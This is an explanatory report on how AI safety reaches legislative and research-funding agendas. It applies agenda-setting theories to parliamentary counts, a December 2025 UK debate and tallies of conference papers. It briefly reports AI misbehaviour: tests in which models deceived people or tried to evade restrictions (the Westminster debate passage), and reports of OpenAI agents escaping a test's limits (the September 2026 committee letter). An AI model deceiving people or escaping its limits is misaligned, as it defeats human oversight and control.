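# How AI safety gets onto the agendas of legislatures and research funders, and why it often does not

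## How a problem gets onto an agenda

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Researchers test what AI models can do and look for ways to keep them under human direction. Legislators can require tests, reports or limits, and foundations and government agencies can pay for the research. Legislatures have limited sitting days and committee hours, funders have limited budgets, and both face far more problems than they can take up. Political scientists use the term "agenda" for the short list of problems that an institution is seriously considering at a given time. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems get onto that list.

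The remaining questions are how much attention and money legislatures and research funders give AI safety, and what determines the amount.

Any account of how AI safety gets onto an agenda depends on how the term is defined. In the narrow sense, it covers serious harm from the most capable systems, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that acts against its operators' instructions and that they cannot stop. In the wide sense, it also covers fairness, reliability and privacy, so studies of bias in software that screens job applicants and laws on facial recognition both count.

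The choice between the wide and narrow senses of "AI safety" changes every count. A search of parliamentary speeches would include a debate on faked election videos under the wide sense but mostly exclude it under the narrow one. Funding totals change too, because one accountant may count a grant for making image-recognition software work in fog as safety research, while another counts it as ordinary engineering. The trend can also differ, since a run of privacy bills would raise only the wide count. Two careful people who both use the narrow sense can still reach different totals, because a technique that makes a small model reliable may later help people control a large one. Below, the term has its narrow sense except where a study counts more widely.

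### Discussing, considering, deciding

People can talk about a problem for years without any institution taking it up. The political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, defined the "systemic agenda" as the issues that a political community broadly thinks deserve public attention and fall within a government's authority. John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the starting point for much of the later work, distinguished two agendas within government. The "governmental agenda" consists of the subjects that officials and those who work closely with them are taking seriously at a given time. The "decision agenda" is the smaller set of subjects on which they are actually deciding.

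A poll shows what worries the public, and a committee hearing shows that legislators are considering a subject, but neither means that a vote is coming. Anyone who measures attention therefore has to keep these agendas separate. A surge of attention like the one in the US Congress in September 2026 can put a subject on the governmental agenda without bringing it to a vote.

### Kingdon's three streams

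Kingdon wanted to know why some subjects reach the governmental agenda while others, no less serious, do not. He built on Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen's 1972 model of how organisations choose. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) recounts that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding often exist independently of one another and combine unpredictably. The model does not assume that people identify a problem, then look for a solution, then decide.

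Kingdon reduced this to three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to treat as problems. People may notice these conditions through feedback on an existing programme or through a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event such as an accident. The policy stream consists of proposals, which analysts, officials and academics work on whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the public mood, lobbying and changes of personnel.

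Each stream moves at its own pace. A workable bill can go unused for a decade because nobody is alarmed about the problem it would fix. At other times the public is alarmed but no workable bill exists, or both are present but the government has no interest in either. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, a policy window is open and action is possible for a short time.

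Someone still has to connect the problem to a solution. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people or groups that spend time, money or reputation to get a problem or a proposal onto the agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that these entrepreneurs help to join the streams by showing that the solution they already favour fits a problem competing for policymakers' attention. The solution therefore often comes before the problem, which is the reverse of the order in textbooks on rational planning.

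Later writers have treated getting onto the agenda and becoming law as separate stages. In a 2015 model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which Signé summarises, a problem is joined to a policy idea during an "agenda window" to produce a proposal. Party numbers and vetoes then help determine whether the proposal passes during a separate "decision window".

Kingdon's framework is widely used. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 whose abstracts described them as applying or testing it. Wide use does not show that the framework is correct, and DeLeo and colleagues also quote a 2016 review's complaint that scholars who use Kingdon's terms do not define them the same way. This is a weakness because if scholars can call any period that ended in a law a "window", the framework will fit every success without predicting any.

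### Long stability, then abrupt change

Kingdon describes a process in constant motion, yet most government policy barely changes from one year to the next. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted a single theory to explain both the long stable periods and the sudden changes. They followed eight American issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety, using magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional records and regulatory data. They set out the plan in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for the book that made the theory famous.

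Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium is based on the scarcity of attention. The leaders of a legislature can deal with only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to specialists, such as a committee, an agency or the industry concerned. These specialists may come to hold what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, meaning they control both how people understand the issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it.

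Political pressure tends to produce counter-pressure. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this to a thermostat. A group that gains too much provokes its rivals, legislators pull back, and policy stays within bounds. Occasionally, feedback amplifies a change instead. For example, political leaders sense that the public is worried about the cost of prescription drugs and talk about it more, which makes the public more worried and gives the leaders more reason to talk. Other committees and agencies may join in, and policy can then change a lot in a short time. During these bursts, governments create or redesign institutions, which then keep the new policy stable.

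A problem's sudden rise onto an agenda often comes with a change in how people describe it. In the mid-1950s Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they thought of it as dangerous and slightly suspect. Nuclear power had benefits and risks all along, but Baumgartner and Jones argue that public attention tends to settle on one side of a subject at a time. A description that stresses one side is called an issue frame. AI can be framed as a source of growth, a contest with China, or a danger.

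Eight issues from one country, all chosen by the people who proposed the theory, cannot show how often policy monopolies collapse. The theory also does not predict when a collapse will happen. It suggests that if a long quiet period ends, it will end suddenly, with very little apparent activity beforehand.

### The issue-attention cycle

Attention to a problem also fades. A decade before Kingdon's book, the economist Anthony Downs described how this happens in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about the American public's new enthusiasm for the environment. He thought the public's sense of crisis followed its own cycle more than it followed real conditions.

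At the start a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. Then, often after a dramatic event, the public enters what Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people are frightened but also confident that the country can solve the problem soon. Next they learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. Downs's example was smog, which came from cars that their owners did not want to give up. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually emerging, and the old one gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

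Downs claimed only that some problems go this way. The likely ones hurt a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and make dull news, or have come to. AI safety meets the first two conditions reasonably well, since few people have yet suffered the harms, while many use the products and some companies profit from them. It is doubtful that AI safety meets the third, because machines escaping human control are not dull news.

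Downs offered no data for his issue-attention cycle. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for it in 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. Peters and Hogwood reasoned that these changes reveal political attention better than budgets do, because each change requires an explicit official act, while budgets can rise without one. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment was the most extreme case, with 67 per cent of its changes in the 1970s. Organisational activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just after it.

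In five policy areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after a peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. This figure needs some care because the last "decade" in their data lasts twelve and a half years, to the middle of 1982. Transportation, for example, counts as a rise because it had 20 changes in the 1950s and 22 after its peak in the 1960s, but the 22 changes were spread over that longer period, so the yearly rate fell. The rise is clear in defence and welfare. Downs had expected something similar, arguing that the agencies and programmes a government sets up when public interest is highest almost always outlive that interest.

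### Two oil spills

The history of oil pollution in American waters is long enough to test all three accounts. Congress banned ships from discharging oil in 1924 and passed further modest laws in 1961 and 1973. Comprehensive bills came up regularly in the 1970s and 1980s but attracted little interest (Shigenaka, 2020, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*). On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons. Both houses passed a bill that November, and the final version passed unanimously in August 1990. It required double hulls on tankers, set out who pays for a clean-up and created a fund for cases where the spiller cannot or will not pay. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, credits public outrage over the spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig released about 168 million gallons into the Gulf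 of Mexico (Isacks, *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later*), about fifteen times as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled. No comparable law followed, although Congress did direct most of the resulting penalties to restoring the Gulf coast. Regulators tightened the rules on well equipment in 2016 but relaxed them in 2018.

Kingdon's streams explain the 1990 overhaul well because proposals had been around for years, the wreck supplied the problem, and nobody in Congress voted against the result. They are less help with 2010, since one can suppose that political will or a ready bill was missing only after seeing that nothing passed. Punctuated equilibrium fits the decades of minor laws, the sudden overhaul and the relative quiet since, but it does not explain why the far larger shock in 2010 produced no second overhaul. Downs's cycle shows why speed mattered, as both houses first voted while crews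 still had beaches to clean, and why the fund and the hull rules outlasted the public's interest. But his stage of counting the cost should have weakened the bill, and Congress still required double hulls on tankers without a dissenting vote.

The size of the disaster evidently did not decide the outcome. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They are less certain to open a window for policy change. According to Signé's summary of that work, this depends on conditions such as existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

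### How a research budget differs

Political scientists developed these theories by watching governments make policy and have seldom applied them to research funders, so the theories carry over to funders only by analogy. DeLeo and colleagues sorted their 334 articles using a scheme of twenty-two policy domains that includes real estate and religion but not research funding.

At a public research agency, legislators set the total budget and perhaps some broad priorities. Programme officers, the staff who run individual funding programmes, then write the call for proposals, and its wording largely determines which subjects are eligible. Other researchers judge the applications through peer review. Applications on a new subject can do badly here because few reviewers know the subject well and the applicants have short track records. A private donor can skip most of these steps. A rich person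 who becomes convinced that a problem matters can start paying for work on it within months, without having to win over a majority, and can stop just as quickly.

Congress could pass an oil-spill law using drafts that had been around for years, but a research funder needs applicants who are able to do the work. The supply of applicants therefore plays a role somewhat like that of proposals in Kingdon's scheme, except that young researchers train for fields where they expect grants, while programme officers open calls where they expect good applications. A field can stay small for years because each side is waiting for the other, and it can grow fast once either of them moves.

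Research funding also has levels of agenda. Researchers may discuss a subject at conferences long before any funder has a programme for it, and a programme may exist for some time before its reviewers receive strong applications. Grant totals include only the awards, so they leave out applications that reviewers rejected and projects that researchers never proposed because no call covered them.

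## How much attention legislatures give to AI safety

Legislators talk about AI many times more often than they did ten years ago. How much of that talk concerns AI safety in the narrow sense is harder to measure, because researchers who count speeches usually use categories too broad to isolate catastrophic risk. The limited evidence suggests that the share is small.

### From transcripts to percentages

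Most studies follow the same steps. Researchers collect texts such as speeches, minutes or committee reports. They find the passages about AI with a keyword search or a classifier, a program that learns to recognise relevant passages from examples people have labelled. They then sort those passages by theme and divide the number in each theme by some total, because a parliament that sits for twice as long will produce more speeches about everything.

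The choice of total matters a great deal. Take an invented parliament that holds 2,000 debates a year.

| | First year | Eight years later |
|---|---|---|
| All debates | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Debates that mention AI | 20 | 180 |
| Debates on AI safety | 2 | 18 |
| Safety as a share of AI debates | 10% | 10% |
| Safety as a share of all debates | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Debates on AI safety have multiplied by nine but still make up only a tenth of debates on AI, so campaigners and sceptics can each cite an accurate figure. AI safety's share of all debates is a better measure of its place on the agenda, because it competes for time with hospitals and pensions as well as with other AI subjects. Its share of AI debates is still useful because it shows what legislators have in mind when AI comes up.

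If instead only two of the 180 later debates concerned safety, mentions of AI would still have grown ninefold, but attention to safety would not have grown. Anyone who saw only the number of AI mentions could not tell these two cases apart, and the largest published counts include only AI mentions.

### The rise in mentions

The widest count comes from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute. Its staff searched the minutes of legislative debates in 75 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The number of proceedings containing the phrase rose 21.3 per cent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. The 2024 total was more than nine times that of 2016.

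If spread evenly, 1,889 proceedings would give each territory about 25 a year, which is few for a technology that legislators often call transformative. In this count, a debate on farm subsidies that mentions AI once in passing carries the same weight as a whole afternoon on AI alone.

Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the same figures as evidence of a dramatic growth in parliamentary attention. The article takes them from the AI Index, so it does not confirm them independently. It also cites the Index's count for the US Congress, where committee reports mentioned AI 136 times in the two-year session of 2023–24. That was 83.8 per cent more than in the previous session, which implies about 74 mentions then.

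Witnesses at hearings are a better sign of attention than words in a report, because a committee must use some of its limited time to hear them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Most of the increase since 2017, which Stanford HAI describes as almost twentyfold, came in the year after the release of ChatGPT, and the 2025 figure was 22 per cent below the one for 2023. Two figures are too few to show whether this is the start of a decline or an ordinary fluctuation.

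Stanford HAI also sorted the witnesses from 2017 to 2025 into twelve subjects. General AI governance had the most witnesses, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. Energy, health and finance each have a category, but catastrophic risk does not, so the totals don't show how many witnesses spoke about it. A scientist who warned a committee about losing control of AI systems might be counted under governance, national security, or "user risks, rights, and protections".

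The range of countries involved has widened too. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, tracks inquiries, resolutions, working groups and other parliamentary work in *Parliamentary actions on AI policy*. Bar-Siman-Tov found 50 countries listed there as of August 2025, and the list has since reached 67. Some of that growth may come from better reporting, since the parliaments themselves supply the information.

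### What legislators talk about when they talk about AI

In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) used language-processing software and close reading to study how speakers framed AI in transcripts of speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Talk of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and concerns about ethics and regulation accounted for most of the rise.

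Attention rose in all four legislatures, but their members focused on different issues. Members of Congress stressed defence. Singapore's members connected AI with economic innovation and worker training, while members of the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss members said little about AI and mostly discussed regulation when they did.

The timing makes ChatGPT the obvious trigger, and local politics does not easily explain a simultaneous rise in four such different places. But the AI Act was already moving through the European Parliament when ChatGPT appeared, and its final negotiations would have produced plenty of speeches about regulation in 2023 anyway.

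Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 for narratives, meaning recurring stories about who acts, who benefits and what ought to happen. These narratives stayed largely the same up to the adoption of the AI Act, and ChatGPT had little effect on them, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works. The documents present AI as something governments can manage effectively, call for coordinated regulation, and portray most of the actors as heroes or beneficiaries.

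These findings do not contradict those of Suter and colleagues. One team measured how much members spoke and which frames they used, while the other examined the plot of written documents, which can stay the same even as members speak more. The stability is still surprising, because the subject of the law changed along the way. Bar-Siman-Tov recounts that the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not mention generative AI, which produces text and images, because it was "not yet on the radar of EU policymakers". By the time the Act was finished, generative AI had become the main topic of discussion.

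Baumgartner and Jones argued that a problem's sudden rise onto the agenda often comes with a new description of it. The European Parliament looks like an exception, because attention to AI surged there while the description stayed the same. This matters particularly for AI safety, because if the prevailing view is that good rules will keep AI in order, it leaves little room for a system that its own makers cannot control.

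Participants in the German debate mostly treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy, according to *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024). The study covers 6,421 statements by party representatives, interest groups, scientific experts and public officials, drawn from parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers. It uses discourse network analysis, which records who makes which claim and links the people and groups that make the same ones. Subjects defined as technology and innovation policy tend to go to the ministries and committees whose job is to promote new technology.

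### African governments and the harms they name

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (July 2026) looked directly for AI safety in government statements rather than parliamentary speeches. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union's own. They considered sorting the texts by software but decided the collection was too small and too mixed, so they rated every document by hand.

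Iluobe and Selvan divide AI safety into two categories. "Proximate" safety concerns harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. "Structural" safety concerns slower and larger dangers: a few states or companies gaining too much power through AI, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Both categories are wider than AI safety in the narrow sense, which covers only part of the structural category and the most serious kinds of misuse.

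All thirteen national strategies rated high for their emphasis on development. On safety, Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies rated high and six countries' rated low. Leaders' speeches and statements put less emphasis on safety, and only Morocco's rated high. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety, but its leaders' public statements rated low. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain aspirations beyond what a government can carry out, which may account for some of the difference. The safety concerns raised were overwhelmingly proximate ones, and structural dangers got little attention in either set of documents.

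The ratings are based on thirty-five documents from eleven bodies, about three each, so a single speech can decide a country's rating. There is also no comparison group from other continents, so the ratings cannot show that African governments neglect safety more than others do. Iluobe and Selvan say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first.

One explanation for the gap is that governments short of hospitals, schools and electricity treat safety as a luxury and put it off until later. Iluobe and Selvan think this is partly right but incomplete. Disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening in Africa, so they are hardly distant worries that a government can postpone. Large technology companies also influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

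A more practical explanation is that immediate harms have identifiable victims who put pressure on politicians, and regulators can address these harms with rules they already know how to use. A deepfake of a minister is an obvious problem with a fairly obvious remedy. Concentration of power and loss of human oversight are diffuse and uncertain, and even a government that takes them seriously may not know what to put in a bill.

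Iluobe and Selvan did not test these explanations against each other. But if poverty were the main cause, a rich country with its own AI testing institute should divide its attention differently.

### Ninety minutes in Westminster Hall

The United Kingdom is one such country, and on 10 December 2025 its MPs held a debate entirely on AI safety. The transcript from Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the parliamentary record, shows how each speaker approached the subject.

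Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP and engineer, secured the debate. He thanked the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare it. Another speaker noticed people in the public gallery from ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on the risks of superintelligence. Mohamed defined the subject narrowly, as the possibility that AI systems "could directly harm or kill people" through autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or escape from human control.

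His own speech then ranged much more widely, covering hospital scans, protein folding, chatbots and psychosis, data centres' electricity use, lost jobs and fraud before it reached the loss of control. Mohamed quoted warnings from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and cited the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and industry leaders ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He described tests in which models had deceived people or tried to get round restrictions. He asked the government for an AI bill with cross-party support and suggested a select committee devoted to AI.

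Twelve backbenchers then spoke, each limited to three minutes. Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru devoted his whole speech to the danger that had led Mohamed to call the debate. He cited tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and proposed a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He also wanted Britain to bring the United States and China together for a new summit, and complained that the recent ones had put growth first.

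Six others spent a few sentences on severe risks or the control of advanced systems and most of their time on other subjects. Sarah Russell worried that militaries were building poorly understood models into their hardware, then turned to gender bias. Anneliese Dodds asked whether a future bill would require the most capable models to be tested before release, in a speech mostly about chatbots, hateful content and schools. Martin Wrigley mentioned general AI only to set it aside as "a whole new question". The remaining five did not raise the subject. Jim Shannon described scammers who clone the voices of relatives, Chris Evans spoke about the piracy of novels, and Mark Sewards talked about an AI copy of himself.

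Members who call for more work on AI safety can want a public body to do quite different things. Shockat Adam, one of the six who touched on severe risk, used "safety" in nearly the opposite sense to Mohamed. He criticised the government for turning the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, because the change shifted its focus from bias, discrimination and freedom of expression to cyber-crime, biological misuse and national security.

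The opposition parties' spokespeople did little to bring the debate back. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, spoke mainly about chatbots that discuss suicide, deepfakes and fraud, and said she had not got on to superintelligence. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, did address existential risk, but to argue that hostile states would ignore any international rules and that Britain had to develop its military AI quickly. He also accused the government of repeatedly postponing the "binding regulation" of the most powerful models its manifesto had promised.

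The minister, Kanishka Narayan, had about eight minutes to answer everyone. He said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, under existing laws on data protection, equality, competition and online safety. He promised to look further at chatbots and described a new offence covering AI models optimised to produce child abuse material. His only comment on a bill was that the government does not speculate about legislation.

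Narayan came closest to Mohamed's subject when he discussed the AI Security Institute. He said that it had tested more than 30 advanced models and that companies were using the results to strengthen their safeguards in areas such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. This is safety work in the narrow sense, although Mohamed had pointed out that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. The minister did not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. He answered Lake's proposal for a prohibition with a general assurance that Britain was working with its allies on security standards and responsible norms.

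The debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but cannot hold a formal vote on it. Members agreed without opposition to the motion "That this House has considered AI safety". In Kingdon's terms, AI safety was on the governmental agenda for an afternoon but was not close to reaching the decision agenda.

A rich parliament behaved much as the African governments did in their public statements. Members who had come to discuss AI safety talked mostly about familiar harms with visible victims, and several mentioned worries that constituents had raised with them. One debate among self-selected members is weak evidence, but it fits the practical explanation better than the luxury-goods one.

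Parliament returned to the subject in 2026. The House of Lords took an oral question on superintelligence in January, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Westminster Brief also records that in May an MP asked the government about warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats. A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control quotes Narayan as saying that many experts take the danger seriously, so his silence in December did not mean he would never discuss it.

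### Why the counts are hard to read

A researcher could classify the December debate for a dataset in several ways. Judged by its title, all of it was about AI safety. Of the backbench speeches after Mohamed's, one in twelve was about safety in the narrow sense, or seven in twelve if a few sentences are enough. A category like "ethics and regulation", the leading theme in the four-legislature comparison, would probably include both Russell on gender bias and Lake on superintelligence. The surge that Suter and colleagues found could therefore include a large rise in concern about catastrophe or almost none.

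Keyword searches miss some relevant speeches and pick up some laws that are mostly about other subjects. Dodds, the one backbencher who asked about compulsory testing of the most capable models, used only the abbreviation "AI", so a search of individual speeches for "artificial intelligence" would miss the question. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) includes among the AI laws of 2024 a French law on online piracy and broadcasting, which refers to AI as a tool for finding copyright infringements, and a $1.26 billion Massachusetts information technology act, which provides $25 million, about 2 per cent, for AI and machine learning.

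A change in counting method can alter the totals even when legislatures have done nothing. The 2025 edition of the AI Index counted 27 AI laws in the United States between 2016 and 2024. The 2026 edition used a different method and counted 25, although it covered one more year. Russia had 20 in the 2025 edition, tied with Portugal for second place, but the 2026 edition lists it among the countries that had passed very few, if any. Readers who compare the two editions without checking the notes could wrongly conclude that countries had repealed AI laws.

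Counts of speeches also leave out legislators' written work. On 4 September 2026 the House of Commons committee on science and technology wrote to Narayan, by then a minister attending cabinet, to ask for an update on AI safety. The letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), begins with reports that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July. In it, the committee asks the responsible minister a specific question about control. This is arguably more pointed attention than most of the December speeches gave, but a search of debates would not find the letter.

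The comparative studies of speech also stop in 2024, so they miss the surge in the US Congress in September 2026. How much legislators talk about a subject is, in any case, a poor guide to how much legislation they pass on it. By Stanford HAI's count, members of Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed four.

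## How much money and research effort goes to AI safety

Estimates of AI safety's share of AI research range from about 2 per cent to more than 8 per cent. They differ mostly because they cover different years, use different definitions of safety and divide by different totals.

### The 2 per cent figure

The lowest estimate comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which uses software to sort a large collection of academic articles by subject. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or 2 per cent of all research on AI. The number of AI safety articles published each year roughly quadrupled over that period.

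ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety, since the field had no accepted standard for what to include. Its staff tested and revised the definition by labelling articles by hand, then trained a model to find more like them. They kept the definition very broad, and the prominent clusters include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (planting bad examples in the data that a model learns from). The 2 per cent therefore covers AI safety in the wide sense, and the share for the narrow sense must have been smaller. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported from the same data that 5 per cent of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 concerned safety, compared with 1 per cent of those by Chinese authors.

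ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, raised the count to about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. Safety's share of AI research stayed at about 2 per cent because the rest of the field grew too.

The newest data cover 2019 to 2024 and imply that safety's share of AI research articles is nearer 3 per cent. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, which it gives as 21 per cent of all safety articles, so the total must be about 56,000. It also attributes 459,932 AI articles to Chinese authors, or 25 per cent of all AI articles, which implies a total of about 1.84 million.

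ETO changed its data between the two editions, which may explain some or all of the rise from 2 to 3 per cent. The previous edition attributed about 13,500 safety articles to American authors (30 per cent of 45,000). The new edition attributes fewer to them, even though it drops 2018 and adds 2024, when output was much larger. American researchers almost certainly did not reduce their output. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations and a revised classification of fields.

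### One paper in twelve at the leading conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences that reject most submissions. In 2026 a team with a small grant from BlueDot Impact, which trains and funds people to work on AI safety, classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three of the most important, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The team used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper. The safety class covers work on the most capable systems and on models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, so it comes close to the narrow sense of AI safety.

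| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold and their share about twenty-five-fold. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024. Conferences accept papers months after researchers write them, so 2024 was the first full year of papers written after the release of ChatGPT. The figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This lowers the count but should not change the percentage much, because the three conferences have had similar shares. Even without NeurIPS, the other two conferences accepted more safety papers in 2026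 than all three did in 2025.

The 8 per cent share and ETO's 3 per cent cover different years, so they are not directly comparable. From 2019 to 2024, the years in ETO's latest data, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9 per cent. This is below ETO's figure, as one would expect from a narrower definition.

### How far to trust the classification

A language model that sees only a title and an abstract will make mistakes, especially at the border between safety and ordinary reliability. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides a partial check. The paper, which argues that the field ignores harm to Black communities, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. Using a similarly narrow definition, it found that safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, close to the 6.1 per cent in the table. The match is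 weaker evidence than it looks, because both projects used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to classify many of the same papers.

Silva therefore ran samples through a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was a real aim of the paper or a side note. The second figure is weaker than it sounds, because about 77 per cent of the papers passed the second test, and two models that each passed 77 per cent at random would agree about 65 per cent of the time. A human reviewer looked at 34 papers on which the models split and agreed with the original model on 29.

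The estimate depends as much on how strictly safety research is defined as on how accurately papers are classified. Silva's first pass marked 3,172 papers as safety, and dropping those that mentioned safety only as a side note left 2,182, almost a third fewer. Adding papers on fairness, privacy and other ethical questions would raise the 2025 share from 6.4 to 12.4 per cent.

Conference counts also leave out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where a good deal of safety work appears. They leave out the same kinds of writing on other AI subjects, so they could either understate or overstate safety's share of AI research.

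A larger worry is that the rise overstates how much researchers' work has changed. Both definitions concern highly capable systems, and few of those existed in 2019. A researcher who made image classifiers harder to fool that year might now do much the same for chatbots, but only the later papers would count as safety. Authors may also mention safety in their abstracts more often because the subject has become fashionable. Neither effect plausibly explains a twenty-five-fold increase, but both probably contributed.

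### What the safety papers are about

Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 are on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Another 457 are on alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. A further 298 are on adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, and 286 are on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. These four subjects make up 73 per cent of the total.

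Far fewer papers address the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe. There are 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception by models, 9 on control (methods that limit the damage from a model working against its operators) and 3 on biological risk. These 101 papers, spread over eight years, make up 4.3 per cent of the safety papers and 0.18 per cent of all accepted papers. Silva's count for the same subjects is lower, at 28 of 2,182 safety papers.

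These totals somewhat understate the relevant work because each paper is counted under only one main subject. A paper on a tool that reads a model's internal activity to detect lying, for example, would probably be counted under interpretability. Still, few papers address how to contain a system that resists its operators, despite a large increase in safety papers overall.

Under a wider definition of AI safety, the typical paper has even less to do with catastrophe. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases in November 2023 for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", added others by following citations, and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this as a reason to define AI safety broadly and to treat it as a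 continuation of ordinary safety engineering. Anyone worried about loss of control also has reason to check how many of the papers in a large total address it.

Most of the growth in safety papers at the three conferences came from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations and donors that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie, through an author's employer or the acknowledgements. In 2026, about 16 per cent did (150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve). The true share is somewhat higher because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and missed some acknowledgements. But specialist donors pay for only part of the research, and much of the rest depends on universities, companies and public funders.

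### What one public funder paid for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a large share of American academic computing research but had not published a total for AI safety. *Trust Issues*, from the policy research group the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimated a total for the wider category of "trustworthy AI". The researchers ran a keyword search on awards from NSF's computing directorate for the fiscal years 2018 to 2022, which returned around 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. They drew 100 grants at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, discarded the irrelevant grants and sorted the rest by main purpose.

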